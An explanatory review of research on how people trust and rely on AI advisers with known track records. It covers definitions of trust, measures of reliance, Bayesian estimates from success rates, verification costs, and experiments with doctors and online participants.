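# Trust in AI Advisers with a Known Track Record: The Roles of Reliability, Dependence and Vulnerability

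## What do trust, reliance, dependence and vulnerability mean when someone takes advice?

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who then makes the final decision. Doctors consult such systems about diagnoses, and investors consult them about portfolios. Researchers who study trust in AI advisers look at what people believe and say about these systems and how far they act on the advice. If an adviser has a known track record, meaning past successes and errors that the user can see, researchers can compare the user's behaviour against that record. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish advisory systems from "performative" ones, which act on their own, and from systems that act unless a human overseer steps in.

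Suppose a woman has to put her savings into one of two plans. She leans towards plan A, but her AI adviser recommends plan B. The screen shows the adviser's *track record*: it picked the better plan in 18 of its last 20 recommendations. The adviser's *perceived trustworthiness* is her judgement of whether it is able and honest. She *trusts* the adviser if she is willing to stake her money on the recommendation because she expects that to go well. She *relies* on it if she puts the money into plan B. Her *vulnerability* is how much she stands to lose if plan B is a bad choice, or if the adviser recommended it to earn a commission. Her *dependence* is how far she lacks another way to decide, perhaps because she knows nothing about finance, has no time to read the terms, or has nobody else to ask.

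Someone taking advice can be very vulnerable but barely dependent on the adviser, or the reverse. An accountant who takes advice on investing her whole pension has a lot to lose, but she can check the advice line by line. A tourist who cannot read the menus and lets an app choose between two cafés risks only a bad lunch, but he depends on the app entirely.

### Two definitions of trust

Researchers on trust in AI mostly take their definition from one of two papers, neither of them about AI advisers. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about people who work together, and defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not there is any way to monitor or control that party. Being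 vulnerable, in the paper's usage, implies having something important to lose. The willingness itself carries no risk. A saver who trusts an adviser, for example, takes a risk only when she moves her money, and the paper gives that step a separate name, "risk taking in relationship".

They also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring bad news. (An adviser that picked the worse of two plans in 18 of 20 cases would also be predictable, and even useful, since the saver could do the opposite, but she would hardly trust it.) Cooperation doesn't prove trust either, because people cooperate with those they distrust when someone else will punish cheating or when they have no alternative. A saver with nobody else to ask may therefore follow her adviser without trusting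 it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the truster is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine, though some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it. Lee and See came to the subject from engineering, and partly from accidents such as the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

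Lee and See placed this attitude in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

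Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, while Lee and See define it as an attitude that comes before any willingness. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue that these definitions are compatible. On their account, a person weighs an attitude towards the adviser against the perceived risk, then forms an intention to follow the adviser or not. They propose calling the intention "trust" and the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". Other writers use the terms more loosely, but they still distinguish trusting an adviser from acting on advice. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people select among AI advisers, distinguishes the willingness to accept vulnerability from acting on the advice.

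### Vulnerability as a condition and as a cause

Both definitions mention vulnerability, but only to specify when the word "trust" applies. If the saver has nothing to lose, the question of trusting the adviser does not arise. Whether she trusts it more with £50,000 at stake than with £50 is a separate, empirical question. She might trust it less because she examines it more closely. She might talk herself into trusting it because she is too frightened to choose alone. Or her opinion of the adviser might not change, but she might follow it less because a mistake would ruin her. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary the stakes and measure her attitude separately from her behaviour.

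Dependence has the same double role. Lee and See write that trust is a consideration only when the truster depends on the other party for something that serves the truster's goals, which again makes dependence a condition for trust rather than a cause of it. According to Mayer and colleagues' survey of the literature, a 1978 paper by Frost, Stimpson and Maughan did count dependence on the other party among the sources of trust. Mayer and colleagues themselves treat the stakes and the available alternatives as part of the context, which can change what a person does while trust stays constant. They allow that the context can also affect the judgement of trustworthiness.

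### From the record to the decision

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe the usual model as a chain. A system's actual trustworthiness, the qualities that make it worth trusting, influences its perceived trustworthiness. Perceived trustworthiness leads to an attitude of trust, which can lead to trusting behaviour. In the saver's case, the adviser's real rate of good recommendations affects her impression of it, which affects her willingness to stake money on it and, in turn, where she puts the money. Any of these links can fail. Everett and colleagues point out that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program the user's trust, because trust is an inference that the user draws.

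The inference covers more than competence. Mayer and colleagues named three qualities people look for: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Everett and colleagues divide trust more broadly into *performance trust*, which is confidence that a system is able and reliable, and *moral trust*, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. They think sincerity matters more now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" to their users. People can have moral trust in a machine that has no morals, because this trust depends only on how they see the machine. A tally of 18 out of 20 is good evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of good intentions.

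Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the adviser's actual reliability. Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how finely trust separates levels of capability. If the adviser's success rate dropped from 90% to 60% and the saver's trust barely moved, her trust would have poor resolution.

Mayer and colleagues place risk between the attitude of trust and the behaviour. They propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, apart from any considerations about the other party, and act only if their trust is greater. A saver might therefore follow an adviser's plan with £50 but not with £50,000, even if her opinion of the adviser is the same in both cases. Afterwards she sees how the plan did and revises her view of the adviser, which affects her next decision.

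Wisniewski and colleagues say they adopt this account of risk, but they use "perceived risk" to mean the gains and losses a person expects *without* the AI's help. In their example, a driver whose usual road may be blocked has more reason to follow the navigation system if the prospects on that road are worse. In Mayer and colleagues' model, by contrast, more perceived risk makes people less likely to act on their trust. Mayer and colleagues' "risk" is close to vulnerability and Wisniewski and colleagues' is closer to dependence, so a study that reports an effect of "risk" could mean either.

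### The standard experiment

Most experiments on advice use a set-up called the judge–adviser system. A participant answers a question alone, receives advice, and answers again. If the answers are numbers, the experimenter can calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

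Say the saver thinks she should put away £300 a month, the adviser recommends £500, and she settles on £360. She has moved £60 out of a possible £200, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it outright. Her shift matches the typical one of around 30% that Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) report in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*.

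Someone who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it whole on the other 30% averages 0.3, the same as someone who moves 30% of the way towards the advice every time. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) looked for this difference by giving 89 people a long run of near-identical judgements. Participants estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a moving display, saw a machine's recommendation and revised their estimate. Each person completed enough trials to be analysed separately. Some gave more or less weight to advice that fell far from their own estimate, but simple averaging described the group best.

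The formula can also give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the saver says £300, the adviser says £302 and she ends on £310, the weight is 5. Researchers therefore exclude small gaps and cap extreme values, but these choices can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, the estimated weight was 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. A calculation that excluded gaps below five units and forced every ratio to lie between 0 and 1 gave 0.41 and 0.44, respectively. It is therefore risky to compare weights across experiments and safer to compare them within one, as researchers do to find out whether people give advice less weight (*algorithm aversion*) or more weight (*algorithm appreciation*) when it comes from a machine instead of a person.

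When someone must choose between plan A and plan B, they can't move partway toward the advice. Researchers then use the *switch rate*, which is the share of cases where the user switched to the adviser's choice after first choosing differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside a cruder measure, the share of all final decisions that match the advice. Suppose the saver makes 20 choices, agrees with the adviser from the start on 12, and switches on 2 of the other 8. Her final decisions match the advice 70% of the time, but her switch rate is only 25%. The switch rate measures reliance better because people who agree with a machine may have ignored it. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their own reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed.

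In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) count changing an answer to match wrong advice as over-reliance, and refusing to change it to match correct advice as under-reliance. Doctors in their experiments accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

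These measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person couldn't know when deciding. A saver with nothing better to go on is sensible to always follow an adviser that is right nine times in ten, yet she scores 100% for over-reliance because she followed the advice every time it was wrong. In a stricter sense, *overreliance* is following wrong advice more than the available evidence warrants, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice more than the evidence warrants. To show either, a researcher has to work out how much reliance the evidence warranted.

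### What questionnaires and behaviour capture

Mayer and colleagues thought that trust would be the hardest part of their model to measure, and recommended a survey about people's willingness to be vulnerable. Existing questionnaires cover many other things. Everett and colleagues tabulate twelve of them, with between 3 and 40 items. One widely used scale mixes items on performance ("The system is reliable") with items on morality ("The system has integrity"). Another includes items on perceived risk, such as the belief that using the system could have negative consequences. If those items were added into a single trust score, higher stakes would change the score almost by definition. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, even asking people directly how much they trust an AI measures perceived trustworthiness rather than the intention to follow it.

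Behavioural measures have the opposite weakness, because they record what people did but not why they did it. These measures include the weight of advice, the switch rate, and the money that players hand to a partner in an economic experiment called the trust game. The saver may choose plan B because she trusts the adviser, has no other way to decide, or wants to finish deciding. Love and colleagues call the shift towards the advice a behavioural measure of trust, but by Lee and See's distinction it measures reliance.

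People often report more or less trust in an adviser than their use of its advice would suggest. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, and a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but moved about equally far towards the advice of each. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it on 61% of the final trials. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no relation between overall ratings of the AI and reliance on its advice, although participants gave those ratings only at the end. Srinivasan and Thomason instead asked for a trust rating from 0 to 10 after each of 30 cases, so they could compare each rating with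 what the person did next.

### Stated and experienced records

The saver could learn about the 18 successes in two ways. The screen could show her the figure, which is a *stated* record, or she could follow the adviser through all 20 recommendations and see how each turned out, which is an *experienced* record.

Experiments on advice have mostly described the adviser to participants, often in words rather than figures. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, instead told some participants how accurate their AI adviser was. They switched to the AI's guess in about 18% of the transcripts, compared with about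 24% for participants who weren't told.

Love and colleagues' participants had an experienced record. After every trial they received *feedback*, which showed the true proportion of colours and how far off the participant and the machine had each been. A person who learns this way sees which cases the adviser got wrong and in what order, but has to keep count, and early on has only a few cases to judge by. Without feedback, the saver could receive all 20 recommendations and know only how often the adviser had agreed with her.

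## How much should a track record change what a user does?

The saver's adviser picked the better plan in 18 of its last 20 recommendations, a success rate of 90%. If she had no idea beforehand how good the adviser was, her estimate of its reliability should be a little lower than that. Using the success rate itself as the estimate would make an adviser with four successes in four attempts infallible, which four attempts are too few to show.

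### From a record to an estimate

Let $r$ be the adviser's true success rate, meaning its chance of being right on any one question. Suppose the saver starts out thinking that every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Suppose too that the questions are alike and that one error does not make another more likely. An adviser with rate $r$ produces 18 successes and 2 errors, in a given order, with probability $r^{18}(1-r)^2$. She should weight each possible rate by that number, because a rate that would often produce such a record is more credible than one that would seldom do so. The probability that the next recommendation is right is then the weighted average of $r$:

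$$\frac{\int_0^1 r \cdot r^{18}(1-r)^2\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^{18}(1-r)^2\,dr} = \frac{19}{22} \approx 0.86$$

For $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the same calculation gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$, as if she had added one imaginary success and one imaginary error to the record.

Her estimate should fall to 19/23, or about 0.83, if the next recommendation turns out badly, and rise to 20/23, or about 0.87, if it turns out well. An error lowers the estimate by nearly four percentage points and a success raises it by about half a point, so a user who reacts more strongly to an error than to a success isn't necessarily being unreasonable. But this difference doesn't justify dropping the adviser after one error.

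Four successes out of four give an estimate of 5/6, or about 0.83, which is lower than for the adviser that made two errors in 20. A short perfect record is weak evidence because mediocre advisers often produce one. An adviser that is right 70% of the time gets four in a row about 24% of the time. After four out of four, the saver should still think there is a 17% chance that the true rate is below 70%, compared with about 3% after 18 out of 20.

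The uniform prior is a slightly odd choice for a question with two options, since few advisers do worse than a coin. If she considers only rates between 0.5 and 1, the estimate after four out of four rises to 0.85, but the estimate after 18 out of 20 stays at 0.86, because the prior matters less as the record gets longer.

Often the user has both a stated figure and some experience of her own. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a model of how people check AI verdicts and what they learn from checking, combines the two in one formula:

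$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the stated accuracy, $\kappa$ is the number of cases the user treats that statement as being worth, and $m$ is the number of verdicts, out of $n$, that the user has seen proved right. With $\rho_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$, this is the formula above. Suppose the company advertises 90% accuracy and the saver then sees three good recommendations out of five. If she counts the advertisement as 20 cases, her estimate is 0.84, and if she counts it as 5, her estimate is 0.75. Trattner uses the formula to describe what people do and lets $\kappa$ vary from person to person. How large $\kappa$ should be depends on how many cases the company tested and whether she has reason to believe the company. These estimates all assume that the next question resembles those in the record, which it may not.

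### When the user and the adviser disagree

The saver has her own opinion too. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, her adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 56, only the adviser is right on 24, only the saver is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on 38 questions, and the adviser is right on 24 of those:

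$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

When the user and the adviser disagree, she should be 63% confident in the adviser's answer, not the 80% in its record, because her own view is evidence against it. When they agree, their shared answer is right on 56 of 62 questions, or 90%.

A confidence of 63% is still enough to follow the adviser. If she does so every time, she gets 80 questions right instead of 70. But she can do better if she knows which questions she is good at. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. The adviser is right 80% of the time on both. When they disagree on a question she is good at, the adviser is right only 31% of the time. If she keeps her own answers to those questions and takes the adviser's on the rest, she gets 85 right, more than either would alone.

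Researchers call this result *complementary performance*. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that a user who goes by past performance alone can't achieve it, since the best she can do is always follow whichever party has the better record. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. If an automatic score assigns every answer the language model's overall success rate, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. An overall track record has the same limitation.

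The 63% figure also depends on the saver's and the adviser's errors being independent. They might not be, for instance if both relied on the same misleading brochure. The table keeps their success rates at 70% and 80% and varies how often both are wrong.

| Both wrong, out of 100 questions | Disagreements | Adviser right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
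| 0 | 50 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 (independent errors) | 38 | 63% | 90% |
| 15 | 20 | 75% | 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 78% |

The more the user's errors overlap with the adviser's, the less she learns from their agreement, and the more likely the adviser is to be right when they disagree. In the last row, the adviser errs only when she does, so she is wrong whenever they disagree. In every row, she gets ten more answers right by following the adviser whenever they disagree. She can therefore decide whom to follow without knowing how much their errors overlap, but she needs to know this to decide how sure to be of the answer.

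### What the stakes change

So far the saver has had only two options, and she may have a third, which is to check the advice before acting. Let $p$ be the probability that the advice is right, $L$ the loss if she acts on wrong advice, and $c$ the cost of a check that catches every error in time. Accepting without a check costs her $(1-p)L$ on average, so she should skip the check when

$$(1-p)L < c$$

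If the adviser is right with probability $p = 0.95$ and a check costs the user £2 of her time, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost her more than £40. If she uses the probability of 0.86 that she can infer from 18 successes in 20, the threshold is about £15.

When the stakes are high, no track record a user is likely to see would justify skipping a cheap check. If she could lose £50,000, the chance of an error would have to be below 1 in 25,000 before skipping the check made sense. Starting from a uniform prior, she would need to see about 25,000 recommendations in a row turn out well to reach that threshold.

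Checks in real life miss errors, and correcting an error takes work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build both into a model of an employee who hands a task to an AI system. In their model a check pays only if

$$(1-p)\,\varphi\,(qL - k) > c$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of errors that the check catches, $q$ is the chance that the employee then does the task correctly, and $k$ is the cost of redoing it. If the saver's £2 check catches only half the errors, the turning point doubles to £80. If she also gets the answer right only 70% of the time after finding an error, and spends £5 of effort on it, the turning point is about £121. People who are bad at spotting errors therefore have less reason to look for them. Huang and colleagues show that small differences in this ability can tip one employee into checking and another into passing the AI's work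 straight on. Neither needs to be biased or mistaken about the AI. The trouble is that the employee weighs only the employee's own losses. A mistake that costs a firm £300 may cost the person who let it through £30, and at £30 it isn't worth spending £2 on even a perfect check of an AI that is right 95% of the time.

A check can also fail in the same cases as the adviser. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a verifier that errs in 2% of ordinary cases. In the worst version, it also errs every time the AI systems it is checking fail together. A saver who checks one AI's recommendation by asking another AI trained on similar data may have this problem, and could not detect it from the checker's overall success rate.

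She could also reject the advice without checking it. Kiyani and colleagues compare the expected losses from accepting, checking and rejecting, and prove that the best policy has two thresholds. The user accepts when $p$ is above the upper threshold, rejects when it is below the lower one and checks in between.

When a user can accept advice, check it or decline it, higher stakes do not always call for more checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a model of AI agents that can verify a stored memory before using it, shows that the demand for checks can rise with the stakes and then collapse. Suppose turning the advice down costs the saver £20 in missed returns, and her £2 check catches half the errors. With $p = 0.95$, accepting is cheapest if wrong advice would lose her up to £100, and checking is cheapest from there to £700. Above £700, the errors that the check would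 miss are too expensive, and she should decline. An experimenter who saw people check less at the highest stakes might think them careless, even though they had good reason to stop checking.

### What the alternative changes

Two users who agree about how reliable an adviser is can still have reason to treat its advice differently. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, someone who would otherwise toss a coin would gain ten right answers per hundred by following it, while someone who is right 70% of the time alone would lose ten by always following it.

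Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, state the general rule for errors that follow no pattern a person could detect: the person should always follow the AI if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse. The relevant comparison is with the next best option, and dependence is the lack of a good one, including a good way to check the advice. If the saver has no one to ask and a check would take a day's reading worth £20, the turning point for an adviser that is right 95% of the time moves from £40 to £400. She should accept more advice unchecked because checking takes so much work, even though her opinion of the adviser has not improved.

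If a wrong answer costs the same whoever gives it, higher stakes do not change whether a user does better by following the adviser or ignoring it. Raising the loss from £50 to £50,000 multiplies the expected cost of both options by a thousand. Higher stakes do change how much it is worth paying to find out more or to avoid the decision altogether. They would affect the adviser's reliability only in special cases, such as when an adviser earns more by misleading clients who invest more.

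Two people can hold the same belief about an adviser and rationally differ in whether they follow its advice and whether they check it. An experiment on stakes or dependence therefore has to measure belief as well as behaviour.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance on an AI as following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that this definition leads to a contradiction. People who work with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet under the usual definition, most of the loss in the same experiments comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow the AI too much.

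Fok and Weld call the usual definition *outcome-graded* because it depends on how the advice turned out. They prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew.

Schemmer and colleagues keep the outcome-graded approach but look only at cases where the user and the AI start out with different answers and one of them is right. They calculate two rates:

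$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the user adopted right advice after a wrong first answer}}{\text{times the user's first answer was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the user kept a right first answer against wrong advice}}{\text{times the user's first answer was right and the advice wrong}}$$

A perfect score is 100% for both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues describe this as a theoretical goal, because nobody can detect random errors. A saver who sensibly follows a better adviser in every disagreement scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

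*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, while others add them or take their ratio. Looking at either rate alone is a mistake. On a two-choice question, someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements scores 30% for relative AI reliance and 70% for relative self-reliance. These add up to 100%, and only a higher total suggests that the person can tell right advice from wrong.

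Schemmer and colleagues had participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong on half of them. Without explanations from the AI, participants switched to its advice 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore kept their own answers 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues take this to show that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants kept their own answers almost as often when the advice was right, so they could barely tell right advice from wrong.

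Guo and colleagues first ask how well a rational person could have done with the same information. Their measure of reliance amounts to the switch rate. Their *baseline* is the score from always following whichever party is better on average, which is the best anyone can do with a track record alone. Their *benchmark* is the score of a rational person who also uses everything visible about each case. In the example of the saver who is good at half the questions, the baseline is 80% and the benchmark is 85%.

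They then split the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. To reach the benchmark of 85%, the saver has to follow her adviser in the 66% of their disagreements that are on toss-up questions. If she follows it in 66% of disagreements picked at random, she scores about 77%, and all of the shortfall is discrimination loss. If she follows it in only 30% of disagreements, all on toss-ups, she also scores about 77%, but all of the shortfall is reliance loss. A better idea of the adviser's overall accuracy might help her if she follows it too seldom, but it would do little to help her choose the right cases.

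Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came instead from following it on the wrong questions. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the main calculation assumes that a rational person would know more about each question than anyone could, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion. The method also works only for choices between two answers, so it does not cover advice on how much to save.

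### Dermatologists with an 80% accurate AI

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance, but 20 of the 22 tested novices. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's ratings and could change their own. The doctors knew from the start that the AI was 80% accurate. It was right on 19 of the 24 images, and the researchers picked the five errors at random.

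The doctors were right 64% of the time alone and 65% of the time with the AI. If they had always adopted its answer, they would have been right 79% of the time. In 1,953 cases, either the doctor or the AI was right and the other was wrong. The AI was right in 71% of these, compared with the 68% expected if their errors were independent, because the two were wrong together slightly more often than chance would predict. The doctors switched to the AI's answer in only 11% of the 1,953 cases. They switched in 10% of the cases where the AI was right (their relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right (their relative self-reliance).

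The 86% mostly reflects how seldom the doctors changed their minds, rather than good judgement. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they could have, and a wrong answer for right advice in 10%. Küper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the doctors had some ability to tell good advice from bad, because on average the doctors' ratings moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The scoring makes this hard to settle, because any rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. Undecided doctors were therefore marked wrong, and a small movement could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

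The doctors followed the AI far less than its track record warranted, but they may have had reasons. Nobody told them their own accuracy, and they could have believed it was above 80%. A missed melanoma is also worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor who suspects cancer may be right to keep that view when an AI that is wrong one time in five disagrees. The study's accuracy score counts the two mistakes equally.

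The doctors also completed a five-item questionnaire about their trust in the AI. Those who trusted it more accepted more of its right advice and rejected less of its wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis likewise warn that a high trust rating is not evidence of appropriate reliance. The link between the doctors' trust and their reliance was also weak. The dermatology paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. And since the doctors answered the questionnaire after seeing the images, their experience with the advice may have affected their answers. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed it less, and they gained about as little from it as their junior colleagues did.

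## How do users respond to accuracy figures and to errors they see?

Every doctor in the dermatologists' experiment saw the same stated figure of 80%, so the experiment cannot show how that figure affected them. To measure a figure's effect, researchers have to show different people different figures for the same advice.

### Stated figures

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a stated accuracy figure affects trust in a model. They recruited 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about 40 real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one of the pair wanted to see the other again. After the participant's first guess, a machine-learning model gave its prediction, and the participant could change the answer. Some participants read that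 the model had made correct predictions for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. Others saw no figure. Everyone received the same predictions, so only the figure could lead one group to follow them more than another.

On the first 20 tasks, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure. The stated figure accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in switch rates (η² = 0.061) and 4.9% of the variation in the trust participants later reported (η² = 0.049).

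An accuracy figure is most useful when it corrects a wrong expectation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 545 Americans read five transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw the language model GPT-4's guesses and could keep their own answer or take the AI's for each transcript. The experimenters chose the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the participant. About half of the participants learned this score before deciding.

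Participants who didn't know their AI adviser's score expected it to get about three out of five answers right, whichever adviser they had. They swapped their own guess for the AI's on 22% of transcripts with the worst adviser and 25% with the best, compared with 14% and 23% for participants who knew the score. With the worst adviser, uninformed participants' accuracy fell from about 31% alone to 26% with its advice, while informed participants stayed at about 25%.

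Disclosing the adviser's accuracy prevented a loss, but the two groups ended up equally accurate because the uninformed group had happened to start higher, before anyone knew there would be an AI, and so had more correct answers to lose. Informed participants also made imperfect use of the figure. When an adviser picks the right contestant only 20% of the time, each of the other two is right 40% of the time on average. Participants who knew the adviser's accuracy should therefore never have switched to its guess, but they did so on 14% of transcripts.

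### When the figure and the experience differ

Halfway through Yin and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their own score on the first 20 tasks and the model's, which was 80% for every participant. These scores summarised cases the participants had just worked through, but they were not quite an experienced record, since nobody learned which predictions had been wrong.

The original figure still affected switching after that, but η² fell from 0.061 to 0.014. Because η² grows roughly with the square of the differences between groups, those differences roughly halved. In Trattner's formula for combining a stated accuracy with one's own experience, if a user treats the stated accuracy as worth $\kappa$ cases, its share of her estimate after 20 further cases is $\kappa/(\kappa+20)$. That share is one half when $\kappa$ is 20, so participants behaved roughly as if the "large data set" had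 contained 20 people, when it actually contained 500. Someone who gave all 500 full weight, and then saw the model get 16 out of 20, would have lowered an estimate of 90% only to 89.6% and raised an estimate of 60% only to 60.8%.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that people switch in proportion to the accuracy they expect. The participants may also have been sensible to discount the figure, because a model often performs differently in use than on its developers' test data. That was one of Yin and colleagues' reasons for running the experiment. If the saver's questions differ from the company's test questions, she may be right to give her own 20 more weight than the company's 500.

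In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first half. After a score of 100%, participants who had read 90% still switched more than those who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, Yin and colleagues detected no such difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, however, participants who had read 90% followed the model more than those who had read 50%, even after it scored 55%. The observed score also clearly affected how often people followed the model on the remaining tasks, whichever figure they had read.

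Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave the speed-dating task to another 1,224 people and added the model's confidence in each prediction. High confidence scores made participants think a prediction was about seven percentage points more likely to be right (in the groups whose model scored 55% on the first half), but had no reliable effect on how often they switched. In the same groups, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised participants' belief in each prediction by less than three points and their switch rate by 5.5 points. Whether confidence scores or stated accuracy appeared to matter more therefore depended on whether beliefs or behaviour were measured.

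Once participants had seen how the model did on 20 tasks, that score affected how often they switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it more than the model's confidence did. Rechkemmer and Yin think this may have been irrational, given how few tasks the score covered.

### How trust changes after each success or error

A user who learns the outcome of every recommendation can revise her opinion each time. In a simple model of this process, trust is a number $T$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance she gives the next recommendation of being right. After a success, $T$ moves a fraction $a$ of the way up to 1. After an error, it moves a fraction $b$ of the way down to 0:

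$$T \to T + a(1-T) \quad \text{(success)} \qquad\qquad T \to T - bT \quad \text{(error)}$$

Suppose the saver's trust is 0.8 and both fractions are 0.1. A success raises her trust to 0.82. An error lowers it to 0.72, and she then needs four successes to get back above 0.8. Although the fractions are equal, the error changes her trust more than the success does because her trust had further to fall than to rise, as with the estimate she drew from 18 successes in 20. If her trust had started at 0.5, a success and an error would have changed it by the same amount.

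A common claim is that errors reduce trust more than successes increase it. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people used an automated system to find faulty items on a simulated production line. Users' trust settled at a level correlated with the system's accuracy, but failures affected it more than successes did. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a similar finding, that correct decisions do not fully restore the trust lost to an equal number of wrong ones. However, if a system is usually right, even a user who weighs successes and failures fairly would show both patterns.

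To establish a bias, a researcher has to show that $b$ is larger than $a$. One sign would be trust that settles too low. If the adviser is right with probability $p$, trust stops drifting when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

$$p\,a(1-T) = (1-p)\,b\,T$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, trust settles at $p$, the adviser's true accuracy. When $b$ is twice $a$, trust in an adviser that is right 80% of the time settles at about 0.67. A correlation between trust and accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because trust could rise and fall with accuracy and still be too low throughout.

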